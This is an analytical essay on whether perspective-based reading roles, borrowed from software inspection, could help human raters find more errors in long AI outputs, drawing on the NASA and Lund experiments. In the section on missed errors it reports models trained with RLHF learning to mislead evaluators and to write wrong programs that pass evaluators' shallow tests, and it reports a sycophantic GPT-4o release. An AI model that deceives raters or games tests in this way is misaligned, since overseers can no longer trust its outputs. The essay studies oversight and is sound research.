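# Assigning reading roles to people who evaluate long AI outputs: an untested transfer from software inspection

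## What reading roles are, and why they might help people check AI output

Perspective-based reading (PBR) is a software engineering technique for finding faults in documents. Each reader takes the viewpoint of someone who will later depend on the document, such as the tester or the end user of the finished program, and follows written steps suited to that viewpoint. PBR's inventors hoped that readers with different jobs to do would notice different faults, so that three of them would together find more than three people who all read the same way. People who check long AI outputs could divide their work similarly. One rater might read a research report as the person who will act on it, another as an adversary looking for something to exploit, and a third as an auditor who knows the field.

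### Inspection, and three ways to read

In a software inspection, several people read a requirements document, a design or a piece of code to find its defects before anyone builds on it. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) divides the process into three steps. Each reviewer first reads the document alone and lists its defects. The team then merges and discusses the lists, usually at a meeting, and finally the document's author fixes the defects. Michael Fagan, who described the best-known version at IBM in 1976, included the meeting because he assumed a group would find defects its members would miss alone. Later studies suggested that reviewers find most defects before they meet, so researchers turned to what each reviewer does while reading.

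That reading takes a lot of time, so it matters a good deal whether a fourth reader finds anything the first three missed. One release of AT&T's 5ESS switch could require about 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more participants. Porter and colleagues estimate that in one case inspections lengthened the development cycle from 60 weeks to 70.

Usual reading means whatever method the reader already has. Software engineers call it ad hoc reading when that method has no structure. In checklist reading, everyone works through the same list of questions, most of which have yes-or-no answers. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, see four weaknesses in checklists. The questions tend to come from past defects, so readers may overlook kinds not recorded before. The lists are long and rarely explain how to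 answer the questions. Readers leave no record of their analysis, and each of them has to check everything, which can overwhelm them with detail. Porter and colleagues point out that all reviewers have the same general responsibility under both ad hoc and checklist reading. Any variety in what they find has to come from their own backgrounds.

PBR makes the variety deliberate. As Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020) describe it in *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications*, the organizers first identify the document's important stakeholders, then give each reviewer a scenario built around one of them, instead of asking every reviewer to search for every type of problem.

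### A role is a procedure

"Read this as a tester" would be only a label. Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), gave their testers work to do. The reader goes through a requirements document, which states what a program must do, and for each requirement makes up a test that would show whether the finished program meets it. While making up the tests, the reader answers five questions, here in paraphrase:

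1. Is there enough information to identify the thing under test and the criteria for passing, and can you make up reasonable test cases from them?
2. Does another requirement call for a similar test but lead to a contradictory result?
3. Can you be sure the test will give the right value in the right units?
4. Could the programmer interpret the requirement in another way, and would that affect your test?
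5. Does the requirement make sense, given what you know of the application and the general description?

For example, a requirement for a cash machine might say, "The machine shall refuse withdrawals above the daily limit." A reader who tries to write a test for it needs an amount to enter, and finds that the document doesn't state the limit (question 1). The reader then has to decide when to make a second withdrawal, and notices that "daily" could mean since midnight or within the past 24 hours (question 4). Someone reading straight through could easily miss both gaps, because the sentence makes sense without those details.

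The other two roles in the 1996 paper are the designer, who drafts a high-level design from the requirements, and the user, who writes a user's manual. The tester's five questions look much like a checklist, except that the reader answers them about something he or she has just made. The tests, design or manual are also evidence of conformance, meaning how closely the reader followed the procedure.

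PBR combines a role with an active task, so their effects are hard to separate. Before PBR, David Parnas and David Weiss had proposed "active design reviews", in which a reviewer might have to write a program segment using the design under review. Active work of that kind could make anyone read more carefully, even if the whole team did the same exercise. So if a team with three roles does better, the reason may be that its members read from different perspectives, or that each of them has stopped skimming.

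### Counting what a team finds

To score readers, experimenters need to know which errors a document contains, so they usually plant them. Basili and colleagues, for instance, used a 17-page bank teller machine specification with 29 planted errors. To define the measures with a smaller example, suppose a document contains ten known errors, numbered 1 to 10, and two teams of three people read it.

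| | Team with similar readers | Team with different readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A finds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Reader B finds | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Reader C finds | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 7, 8, 9 |
| Average detection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Team coverage | 50% | 90% |

The detection rate is the share of the known errors that one reader finds, and it is 40% for all six people. Team coverage is the share that at least one member finds. The teams differ only in overlap, which is the errors that more than one member reports. Any two members of the first team share three errors, and any two members of the second share one. The 40 points of extra coverage are a complementarity gain because they come entirely from readers finding different errors, while the average detection rate stays the same. A team can also raise its coverage without a complementarity gain if every member finds more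 errors.

These teams are nominal, meaning that their members never have to meet. Basili and colleagues had people read alone and pooled their lists afterwards. With twelve readers, they could have formed only four real teams of three, and earlier experiments had found that meetings did little for coverage. However, nominal teams don't show how a real discussion would go.

Whether reading roles help a team find errors depends on how much a narrow task lowers each reader's chance of finding errors outside it. Suppose three readers work independently and each has a 40% chance of finding a certain error. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the team finds it 78% of the time. Now suppose roles raise the chance to 80% for the reader whose procedure bears on the error and lower it to 20% for the other two. The average is still 40%, but the chance that all three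 miss the error falls to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%, so the team finds it 87% of the time. In this simple model, spreading the chances unevenly always helps if the average stays the same. But roles could also lower the average. If the specialist's chance rises to only 60% and the other two readers' chances drop to 10%, the team finds the error 68% of the time, less often than with no roles.

Pooling collects false alarms too, which are reported errors that are not real. If each member of the second team also reports two false alarms that nobody else reports, the merged list has nine real errors and six false alarms, and somebody has to tell them apart. Inspection teams traditionally did this at the meeting.

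### How people rate long AI outputs now

Much of the current work on judging AI reports and other long documents relies on comparison. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals ranked unlabeled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by people, on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Each comparison took over an hour. Three people graded each AI output, but all came from the task's occupation, so the extra readers added more of the same viewpoint. In *CompareDR* (2026), reviewers of AI-written research reports receive the original query, definitions of five dimensions of quality and two anonymous reports. They choose one report or a tie on each dimension and overall. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three trained annotators compared reports with no rubric (a list of scoring criteria), with a general one and with one written for the specific case.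 The rubric changed between conditions, but the annotators within a condition shared it.

Studies of this kind often report rater agreement, which was 71% in GDPval. Agreement is a sensible goal when raters are meant to produce one score, but it is a poor measure of how many errors they caught, because three people who report identical errors agree perfectly and together find no more than one of them would alone.

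Rubric scoring is the closest thing to checklist reading. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work at three deliberately different levels of quality. Sometimes they scored it with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, and sometimes they chose the better of two documents. The instructions asked them to spend no more than 20 minutes per judgment and allowed them to skim the source documents, which could exceed 100 pages. The median time was 4.7 minutes for a rubric score and 1.9 minutes for a preference. The lawyers' preferences favored the higher-quality version 67% of the time, while their rubric scores did so 54% of the time, barely above chance. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties. These results don't show that preferences are a good way to detect errors. A follow-up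 that reversed which document was longer suggested that about two-thirds of the preference advantage over chance was associated with length, and a preference alone doesn't identify any errors.

Who writes the criteria also matters. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) found that domain experts tend to write criteria about facts, while lay users tend to write criteria about usability. Yet most tools in which AI judges apply criteria assume that a single person sets them, according to *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026).

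With code, the main problem is volume. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Each reviewer's load doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the company had no visible sign of harm. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also report fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

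*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, and only AI reviewers on most of the rest. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, human review was about equally uncommon for both. By the paper's counts, humans reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. For much of this code, the realistic alternative to a reader with a role is no human reader at all, so a scheme that needs three readers will have to justify the extra time.

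### What becomes of an error that raters miss

A defect that an inspector misses stays in one document. An error that a rater misses can affect a model's later outputs, because developers also use rubric scores and preferences to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they typically fit a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the original model to get high predicted ratings. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, the training won't discourage it and may reward it.

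Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with small models that are now old. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Before training, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers; after training on a reward that imitated human judgments, they accepted 65%, though the model had become hardly any more accurate. (The researchers call this a false positive rate. In inspection terms these are missed errors, the opposite of false alarms.)

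Their programming experiment is more relevant to shared reading habits. The evaluators had ten minutes per program and typically checked it with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests evaluators wrote. A fourth evaluator with the same habit would have added little protection, while one who looked for awkward inputs might have added more, although the experiment did not try that.

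Companies also use ratings to decide whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had looked good and users in early trials had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch evaluation tracked it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. A reader assigned to follow a vulnerable user through a long conversation might have turned the testers' vague concern into a specific finding. But someone would have had to think of that role first, and managers would have had to act on the finding.

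A team of raters who follow different role-based procedures might find more of the errors in a long AI output than a team of equally able raters who spend the same time following one shared instruction. No controlled experiment appears to have tested this by early December 2026. A useful one would also have to show whether any gain came from the differences between the roles or merely from giving each rater a better way to read.

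## The NASA experiments of 1994 and 1995

The original PBR experiment left the same question open. Basili and colleagues ran it with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Nominal teams with PBR roles found more planted errors than nominal teams that read in their usual way, and in the main run the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the extra coverage probably came from individual readers finding more errors. Everyone also used PBR on the second of two days, after a day of practice with their usual method.

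### Two days and four documents

The developers wrote flight dynamics software, which calculates such things as a spacecraft's position and orientation. Twelve of them took part in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in the main run in June 1995, all as volunteers. Usual reading meant NASA's own review method, in which readers looked for kinds of problems that the organization had collected over the years. The developers were trained in this method, so the experiment compared PBR with something better than unstructured reading.

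Each person read four requirements documents with planted errors. Two were generic, meaning they described everyday systems. One described the bank teller machine already mentioned, and one of its requirements is that the bank's computer check whether the bank issued the customer's card. The other described a parking garage, was about as long, and had 27 errors. The remaining two documents came from flight dynamics, and each had 15 errors in 27 pages. A typical requirement in these gives formulas for adjusting the times of a spacecraft's measurements.

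| | Monday: usual reading | Wednesday: PBR |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | NASA A, then teller machine | Parking garage, then NASA B |
| Group 2 | NASA B, then parking garage | Teller machine, then NASA A |

Nobody read the same document twice, because a reader who remembered its errors would report them again. On Wednesday the researchers taught each person one role (designer, tester or user) to use for both documents. Two people then graded every list of errors without knowing which method the reader had used.

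The conditions changed between the runs. In the 1994 pilot, people read at their own desks, with phone calls and other interruptions, and practiced only on a generic sample document. In 1995 they read in a university classroom and practiced before every review. The researchers also shortened the NASA documents and cleared up some unintended inconsistencies. They assigned roles at random in 1995, whereas in the pilot they had tried to match roles to experience, but most volunteers were designers.

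These changes may have mattered more than the reading method. With usual reading, the average person found 14% of the errors in a NASA document in the pilot and 47% in 1995. Different people took part, so the new conditions may not explain the whole increase, but the increase is far larger than any difference between usual reading and PBR within a run. Basili and colleagues therefore analyzed the runs separately.

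### Comparing every possible team

Each nominal PBR team had one designer, one tester and one user. A usual-reading team could be any three people who had read the same document in the usual way. Because a lucky combination of people could change the result, Basili and colleagues formed every possible team and averaged their coverage. For example, a group of six with two people in each role could form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 PBR teams and 20 usual-reading teams.

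Ordinary significance tests assume that the scores are independent, and these are not, since each person belongs to many teams. The researchers used a permutation test instead, which compares the real result with the results they would have gotten by shuffling the readers. For the generic documents it works like this:

1. Take the teller machine document, which Group 2 read with PBR and Group 1 read in the usual way. Subtract the average coverage of the usual-reading teams from that of the PBR teams.
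2. Do the same for the parking garage document, where the groups' methods are the other way around, and add the two differences together. In 1995 the total was about 28 points.
3. On paper, swap a reader in Group 1 with a reader in Group 2. The errors that the first reader found in the teller machine document by usual reading now count as PBR results, and those that he or she found in the garage document with PBR count as usual reading. The reverse happens to the second reader. Form all the teams again and recalculate the total.
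4. Repeat this for every possible way of dividing the readers into two groups of the original sizes, and rank the totals from highest to lowest.

The real division could land anywhere in the ranking if the two sets of readings were equally good, but it should rank near the top if the PBR readings were better, because shuffling would then move good lists into the usual-reading teams and worse lists into the PBR teams. There are 3,003 ways to divide the 14 readers of 1995 into groups of eight and six, and the real division ranked second. The p-value is therefore 2/3,003, or 0.0007, which is the chance that a random shuffle would rank at least that high.

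| Documents | Team coverage, usual reading | Team coverage, PBR | Rank of the real division | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 44.3% | 52.9% | 61 of 924 | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 401 of 924 | 0.434 |
| 1995, generic | 48.2% | 62.4% | 2 of 3,003 | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 67 of 1,716 | 0.039 |

Both 1995 results pass the conventional threshold of 0.05. The NASA comparison has fewer permutations because the researchers excluded one of the 14 readers, who didn't know flight dynamics. For the pilot's generic documents, Basili and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 0.1 may be reasonable, since a test with only 12 readers has little power to detect a real difference. A looser threshold also accepts more chance results, so the pilot is weak evidence by itself.

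The coverage figures leave out team discussion and false alarms. Basili and colleagues called for a study with real teams, which a later replication provided. Derek Jones (2015) re-analyzed the original data on his blog *The Shape of Code* and found that the number of false alarms depended partly on whether people used PBR, and that this effect varied with their years of experience. He also found that the number of false alarms rose with the number of pages they reviewed.

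A low p-value also doesn't identify the cause. All the PBR lists came from Wednesday and all the usual-reading lists from Monday, so the real division would rank near the top if people had merely improved with practice. It would also rank near the top if PBR made every reader better at finding the same errors.

### How much came from individuals finding more

Basili and colleagues expected PBR to help teams more than individuals, since each role covers only some of the possible defects. But on the generic documents in 1995, the average individual's detection rate rose from 24.6% to 32.1% (p = 0.0019), which the researchers called unexpected. The other three individual comparisons showed no significant difference.

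Individual improvement could account for about four-fifths of the teams' gain, even if the roles did not complement each other. This rough estimate assumes that all errors are equally hard to find and that readers find them independently. A usual reader misses any given error 75.4% of the time, so three usual readers all miss it 42.9% of the time (0.754³), which gives the team a coverage of 57.1%. PBR readers miss an error 67.9% of the time, which gives a team of three a coverage of 68.7%. The individual improvement alone therefore predicts a rise of 11.6 percentage points, compared with the observed rise of 14.2.

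The same calculation for all four comparisons gives these figures:

| Documents | Average individual rate, usual reading | Average individual rate, PBR | Predicted change in team coverage | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 20.6% | 24.9% | +7.7 points | +8.6 points |
| Pilot, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | −0.4 points | +1.2 points |
| 1995, generic | 24.6% | 32.1% | +11.6 points | +14.2 points |
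| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | +3.1 points | +6.0 points |

In every row the observed change is one to three points larger than the predicted one. The difference could be a small complementarity gain, or it could come from the assumptions, which are clearly wrong in detail. The calculation predicts 57.1% coverage for usual-reading teams on the 1995 generic documents, but they reached 48.2%, probably because some errors are so easy that nearly everyone finds them and others are so hard that a second and third reader usually miss them too.

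Another rough comparison avoids those assumptions. On the 1995 generic documents, a usual-reading team found 1.96 times as many errors as the average usual reader, and a PBR team found 1.94 times as many as the average PBR reader. By that measure the roles added nothing, but the measure is biased against PBR because coverage can't exceed 100%, so the ratio tends to fall as individuals improve. Together, the two calculations suggest a complementarity gain between nothing and a few points. A better estimate would require checking, error by error, whether the roles find different things, as a later experiment at Lund University did.

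An extra 14 points of coverage from the same number of readers is useful whatever the cause. But Basili and colleagues didn't compare PBR teams with teams whose members all did the same active work, such as making up tests, so organizers can't tell from these results whether they need to give readers different roles.

### Usual reading always came first

Comparing each reader with himself or herself made sense because people differed widely in how many errors they found, and this comparison removes most of that variation. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, reports that in 1995 the best reader of one NASA document found 93% of its errors and the worst found 6%. Calculated from the published analysis, differences between people account for about 81% of the total variation in that year's generic scores, and the reading method accounts for about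 8%. With separate groups for usual reading and PBR, 14 people would have been far too few to detect an effect of that size. NASA could spare only 12 to 18 people for two days, at an estimated cost of at least $500 per person per day.

The drawback was that the method and the day changed together. Basili, Shull and Lanubile (1999), in *Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments*, describe any effect of time as "completely confounded" with the effect of the technique. The measured benefit of PBR is too high if people got better at finding errors with practice, and too low if they got bored.

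An obvious remedy is to have half the readers use PBR first. Basili and colleagues rejected it because people who had just learned a detailed procedure would probably carry parts of it into their "usual" reading. They had some evidence for this from a related experiment, in which people who began with another structured technique kept applying it in their second task. The concern is reasonable, but the carry-over would mostly have improved the results that PBR had to beat. An advantage for PBR among people who used it first would therefore have been strong evidence, although the absence of one would have been hard to interpret.

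Basili and colleagues also decided against a control group that read in the usual way on both days, because the volunteers expected to learn something new and a control group would have taken readers away from an already small experiment. They acknowledged that a replication with such a group would be interesting. Without one, they tried to limit practice effects by giving people training documents before the reviews, leaving a day between the sessions and giving no feedback on how many errors anyone had found. The two generic documents were also different enough that reading one should have taught people little about the other.

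These precautions make a large practice effect less likely, particularly in 1995, when training came before every review, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Readers can learn to pace a two-hour review, or get used to the form for reporting errors, without being told their scores. The average individual gain on the generic documents was 7.5 points, so even a modest improvement from practice would account for a good part of it.

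The order of the documents within each day was also a problem. On Monday everyone read the generic document second, when they may have been tired, and on Wednesday everyone read it first. Basili and colleagues acknowledged that tiredness would therefore make PBR look better on the generic documents and worse on the NASA ones. The individual results fit this pattern in both runs. In 1995, the gain was 7.5 points on the generic documents and 4.0 on the NASA documents.

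Jones found direct evidence of an order effect. In a regression model that allows for several measurements of the same person, people detected a larger share of the errors in the first document of each day. The kind of document also affected the share they detected, but using PBR made no noticeable difference.

This weakens the case for PBR, but it doesn't show that tiredness caused all of the original gain. If reading a document first helps equally on both days, averaging the generic and NASA gains cancels that effect and leaves an average individual gain of nearly six points in 1995 and about two in the pilot. Detection seems to have improved between Monday and Wednesday, at least in 1995, but the cause could have been practice and, with so few readers, partly chance. Jones modeled individual detection, so his analysis doesn't directly test team coverage. He suggests that people may have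 had too little time to change their reading habits.

### Readers who fell back on their usual method

Comments from the readers support that suggestion. One said that having a perspective helped because "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!" Another said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Basili and colleagues had the impression that less experienced readers followed PBR more closely, while more experienced readers were more likely to go back to their usual technique. Several readers found this especially tempting with the NASA documents, which resembled their daily work. That could explain why PBR seemed to help less with those documents, but tiredness could also explain it, because the NASA documents always came last on the PBR day.

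Basili and colleagues argue that poor conformance would mean the experiment underestimated PBR's effect, since some of the readings counted as PBR were really done with the usual technique. This is right if PBR would have helped the people who abandoned it. But they may have abandoned it because it got in their way, in which case better conformance could have lowered their scores. The experiment had no measure of conformance that could settle this. In a later version of PBR, Basili, Shull and Lanubile collected the tests and other materials that readers produced and asked readers to note which step had led them to each error. They warn that too much such recording can make a procedure tedious.

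The researchers also argued that assigning roles at random in 1995 may have understated PBR's benefit. PBR is supposed to give people roles they already know, so a developer who had never worked as a tester might do worse in that role than a real tester would. The experiment's own data give this argument little support. The researchers compared the years each person reported having spent in their assigned role (designer, tester or user) with the share of errors they found using PBR. No correlation was above 0.35, and some of the less experienced people appeared to apply PBR better. With 12 to 14 readers in each run, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. Still, if experience in a role doesn't help much, matching people to roles wouldn't have raised the scores much.

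Carver divided the same people into groups with more and less experience of several kinds. In the pilot, people with more testing experience found more errors than the others when they read in the usual way and fewer when they used PBR. He suggests that the procedure may have interfered with how experts work while helping everyone else. But in 1995 the more experienced testers generally did better with PBR too. People with more experience in writing requirements mostly found more errors than the others in the pilot and fewer in 1995. Carver made many comparisons between small groups to generate hypotheses, so a few striking differences would be expected by chance.

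Long familiarity with the old method may matter more than experience in the new role. According to Basili, Shull and Lanubile, reviewers who had used their usual technique longest found it hard to switch, especially when the type of document was familiar. If the same is true of people who check AI output, professional auditors may be the raters least likely to follow a new procedure for the auditor role. Researchers who don't check whether raters follow the procedure could then mistake the auditors' old habits for the effect of the role.

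## The Lund experiment on whether perspectives differ

The NASA experiments couldn't establish whether readers with different roles find different errors, because they compared teams that had roles with teams that had none. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, gave every reader a role and compared the roles with each other. They found no significant difference between roles in how many errors readers found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. The experiment was small, so its tests could have missed a moderate difference. But the paper includes individual error lists for almost all the readers, and a new calculation from those lists suggests that three readers with different roles would have found at most slightly more errors than three who shared a role.

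### Thirty students and two documents

The experiment ran in spring 1998 at Lund University in Sweden, as a compulsory part of a software engineering course. The readers were 30 fourth-year master's students, ten in each role. They read the two generic documents from the NASA experiments, the teller machine specification, with 29 known errors, and the parking garage specification, which had 30 in this version. Each student read only one document, so five students in each role read each document. No student switched methods, which avoids the practice effects that complicate the NASA results.

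Each role came with its own modeling task:

- The user wrote use cases, which describe step by step how someone uses the system to get something done, such as withdrawing money.
- The tester sorted the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, such as amounts above and below a limit, and made up tests for each group. Software engineers call this equivalence partitioning.
- The designer used structured analysis, which breaks a system down into functions and the data that pass between them.

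The researchers wanted to spread experience evenly across the roles. They asked the students to rate their experience with each role on a five-level scale, then assigned the most experienced remaining student to each role in turn. The students practiced on a document about a video rental system before they read the real one. Their grades depended on serious participation, not on how many errors they found. Afterwards, the researchers compared every reported error with the list of known ones and discarded any that didn't match.

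Regnell and colleagues tested three null hypotheses, meaning claims of no difference that a significance test tries to reject:

1. The roles find the same number of errors per hour.
2. The roles have the same detection rate.
3. The roles find the same errors. More exactly, each role's finds are spread over the errors in the same way.

They could not reject any of them. The averages for the first two, calculated from the individual results, are close together:

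| Role | Average detection rate | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 27.8% | 2.8 |
| User | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Tester | 23.1% | 3.0 |

The p-values were 0.46 for the detection rate and 0.49 for errors per hour. That is weak evidence that the roles are equally good. According to the paper's analysis, an experiment of this size would detect true differences as large as the observed ones only about one time in six. Individual students also varied far more than the roles did. One student in the user role found 2 errors in the teller machine document and another found 13.

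The third hypothesis is the important one because PBR depends on the roles finding different errors, not on one role being better than another.

### Did the roles find the same errors?

For each document, the researchers made a table showing how many of the five readers in each role had found each error, with a row for each error and a column for each role. They then used a chi-square test to measure how far these counts departed from those expected if every role's finds were spread across the errors in the same way. The p-value was 0.91 for the parking garage and 0.65 for the teller machine, so neither table showed evidence of a difference between roles.

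These p-values are less reassuring than they look. By the usual rule of thumb, no more than a fifth of the cells in such a table should have an expected count below 5, but with so few readers, every cell in both tables does. Regnell and colleagues acknowledge that their data break the rule, but argue that it is too strict. The test also assumes that the finds are independent, although each reader can report an error only once. This limit makes the counts more even than they would be if the finds were independent, which raises the p-values.

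The data also have a gap. In the table of individual results, reader 25, a user, has 13 errors found in the teller machine document, the highest number in the experiment. But reader 25's column in the table of who found which error contains only zeros. The published test has the same gap, since it uses a total of 28 finds for the users on this document, while their individual results add up to 41.

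The researchers also calculated correlations between the roles. A positive correlation means that the errors many users found were also the ones many testers or designers found. All six correlations were positive, ranging from 0.46 to 0.60 for the parking garage and from 0.26 to 0.50 for the teller machine. Errors that nobody found raise these figures because they count as agreement between the roles. Excluding them lowers the ranges to 0.32–0.49 and 0.04–0.36. The lowest figure, 0.04, is for designers and testers on the teller machine document, which could mean that reviewers in these two roles noticed different things there.

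The 0.5 correlation between different roles could also be due to noise. Two groups of five testers with the same role wouldn't find exactly the same errors either, so their correlation would be well below 1. Without knowing that correlation, it is hard to say whether 0.5 is high or low.

### Why Venn diagrams mislead

Regnell and colleagues drew Venn diagrams to show whether the roles complemented each other, because the NASA paper had used them, but they warned that such diagrams are not very robust. Each diagram has one circle for each role, and an error goes in the overlap of two circles if at least one reader in each of those roles found it.

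In the parking garage diagram, ten errors were found by readers in all three roles, eleven by readers in two roles, and three by readers in only one role. The lists show that each of those last three errors was found by just one of the 15 readers. An error with one finder always falls in a single role's area, even if the roles make no difference, so these three don't show that any error needed a particular role.

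The opposite happens when there are many readers. Suppose each tester has a 50% chance of finding a certain error and each user has only a 5% chance. With five users, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is 23%. With 50 users it is 92%, and the error will almost certainly land in the middle of the diagram, among those found by both roles. So roles tend to look specialized in a small experiment and alike in a large one.

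### What the chi-square test could have detected

Regnell and colleagues had found no difference, so they ran a simulation to check whether their test could have detected one. The simulated document had 30 errors, ten of each of three types. Each role had a higher probability of finding one type than of finding the other two. The researchers varied both probabilities between 5% and 50%, simulated each combination 1,000 times, and counted how often the test gave a significant result.

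They report that the test could detect any gap between the two probabilities larger than 30 percentage points, and a gap of about 20 points when the higher probability was low. From this they conclude that 30 students are enough to detect "relatively small" differences between roles.

That conclusion is too strong. The simulation had ten readers per role on a single document, but each real test had five per role, because half the students read the other document. A gap of 30 percentage points also isn't small when the average reader finds only a quarter of the errors. For example, each role could find 45% of the errors of its own type and 15% of the others.

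Roles as specialized as that would be useful. If the three readers work independently, as in the earlier example, a team with one reader in each role would find about 18.1 of the 30 errors, and a team with all three in the same role would find about 16.1. With a gap of 20 points and the same average, the advantage shrinks to about 0.9 errors. The chi-square test could therefore have missed a difference large enough to matter.

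### Mixed trios and same-role trios

The most direct test of PBR's central idea is to compare a team with mixed roles to a team whose members all have the same role, such as three testers. Both teams do active work and have had the same training, so neither factor can explain an advantage for the mixed team. Either could have explained an advantage for PBR when Basili and colleagues compared it with usual reading. If the comparison gives each role equal weight, the average individual detection rate is also the same for both kinds of team, so any remaining difference in coverage comes from the roles complementing each other.

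Regnell and colleagues did not form teams, but their appendices contain nearly everything needed to do so on paper. The following calculation is new and does not appear in their paper. It uses every possible trio and works like this for each error:

- In a mixed trio, the chance that all three readers miss the error is the product of the three roles' miss rates. The chance that the trio finds it is 1 minus that product.
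- In a same-role trio, the three readers are different people from the same group of five. If three of the five missed the error, the chance that a trio consists of exactly those three is 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or 10%, so the trio finds it 90% of the time. If only two or fewer missed it, every trio includes someone who found it.

For example, four of the five designers, none of the five users and two of the five testers found error 11 in the parking garage document. A trio with one person from each role misses it with a probability of 1/5 × 5/5 × 3/5 = 0.12, so it finds the error 88% of the time. A trio of designers always finds it, a trio of users never does, and a trio of testers finds it 90% of the time. These three average 63%, so mixing the roles raises the chance of finding this error by about 25 percentage points.

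Here are three errors from the same document:

| | Readers who found it (designers, users, testers) | Mixed trio | Same-role trios (designers, users, testers) | Same-role average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error 5 | 3, 2, 2 | 86% | 100%, 90%, 90% | 93% |
| Error 10 | 0, 1, 0 | 20% | 0%, 60%, 0% | 20% |
| Error 11 | 4, 0, 2 | 88% | 100%, 0%, 90% | 63% |

Mixed trios do worse on error 5 because the people who found it are spread evenly across the roles. Each role has so many of them that a same-role trio will almost always include one, while a mixed trio may consist of one person from each role who missed it. If roles made no difference, errors like 5 and errors like 11 would tend to cancel out over the whole document. Error 10, which a Venn diagram would show as unique to one role, doesn't affect the comparison.

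Adding up the chances for all the errors gives the number that an average trio finds:

| | Parking garage (30 errors) | Teller machine (29 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed trio | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Average of the same-role trios | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Three designers | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Three testers | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Three users | 13.6 | 14.8 |

Mixing the roles made no difference on the parking garage document and added about 0.4 errors on the teller machine document.

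The teller machine figures leave out reader 25, who found 13 errors but whose list of them is missing. Counting that reader's zeros as real would give 14.9 errors for the mixed trio and 14.4 for the same-role average. The missing list can't change the result much, since the mixed trio's advantage would be between −0.3 and 1.0 errors whichever 13 errors the reader found. The paper also has conflicting role labels for the parking garage readers. This report uses the labels from the table of individual results, which fit the paper's remark that designers had the highest average detection rate on both documents. The paper's Venn diagram and chi-square table use the other labels, which would make the best parking garage trio three users. The first two rows would be the same with either set of labels.

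If roles made no difference, randomly reassigning the same readers to the roles would typically move the comparison by about 0.4 errors in either direction on each document. This rough estimate treats the errors as independent. Chance variation of this size leaves room for a complementarity gain of two or three percentage points, similar to what the NASA averages suggest. A gain of two errors per document, as in the example with highly specialized roles, would be hard to reconcile with these lists.

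With the labels used here, the best trios on both documents consisted of three designers. This shows that an organizer can lose coverage by replacing a strong procedure with a weaker one for variety. It doesn't justify assigning everyone to be a designer, because the designers' individual detection rates were only slightly higher, the difference was not significant, and the best of three groups will always look good in hindsight.

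Two analyses by Stefan Biffl and his coauthors are more favorable to mixed teams. In *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, Biffl and Halling (2003) combined experimental data with a probabilistic model and found that teams using several reading techniques were considerably more effective than teams using only the best one. Biffl and Gutjahr (2000) offer an explanation in *Influence of team size and defect detection technique on inspection effectiveness*. Each additional reader using the same technique contributes less than the one before, so teams benefit from mixing techniques once they are large enough.

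Mixing roles showed no benefit in teams of five at Lund, just as in trios. On the parking garage lists, a team with two readers in each of two roles and one in the third finds 18.0 errors on average, while a team of five readers in the same role finds 18.3. People may differ more when they use different reading techniques than when they take different roles within one technique.

### Were these the wrong readers, tasks or roles?

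The Lund students had very little industrial experience, which could make the roles look more alike than they would in a company. A professional tester may remember specifications that caused trouble and look for the same problems, while a student who reads as a tester has only the written procedure. But the students' average detection rate of 25.2% was about the same as that of the professionals who used PBR on the generic documents in the NASA pilot, though lower than in the 1995 run. The students therefore seem to have been skilled and motivated enough for the experiment to work. If a role changes what people find only when they have years of experience in it, the benefit comes from recruiting different people rather than from the written procedure.

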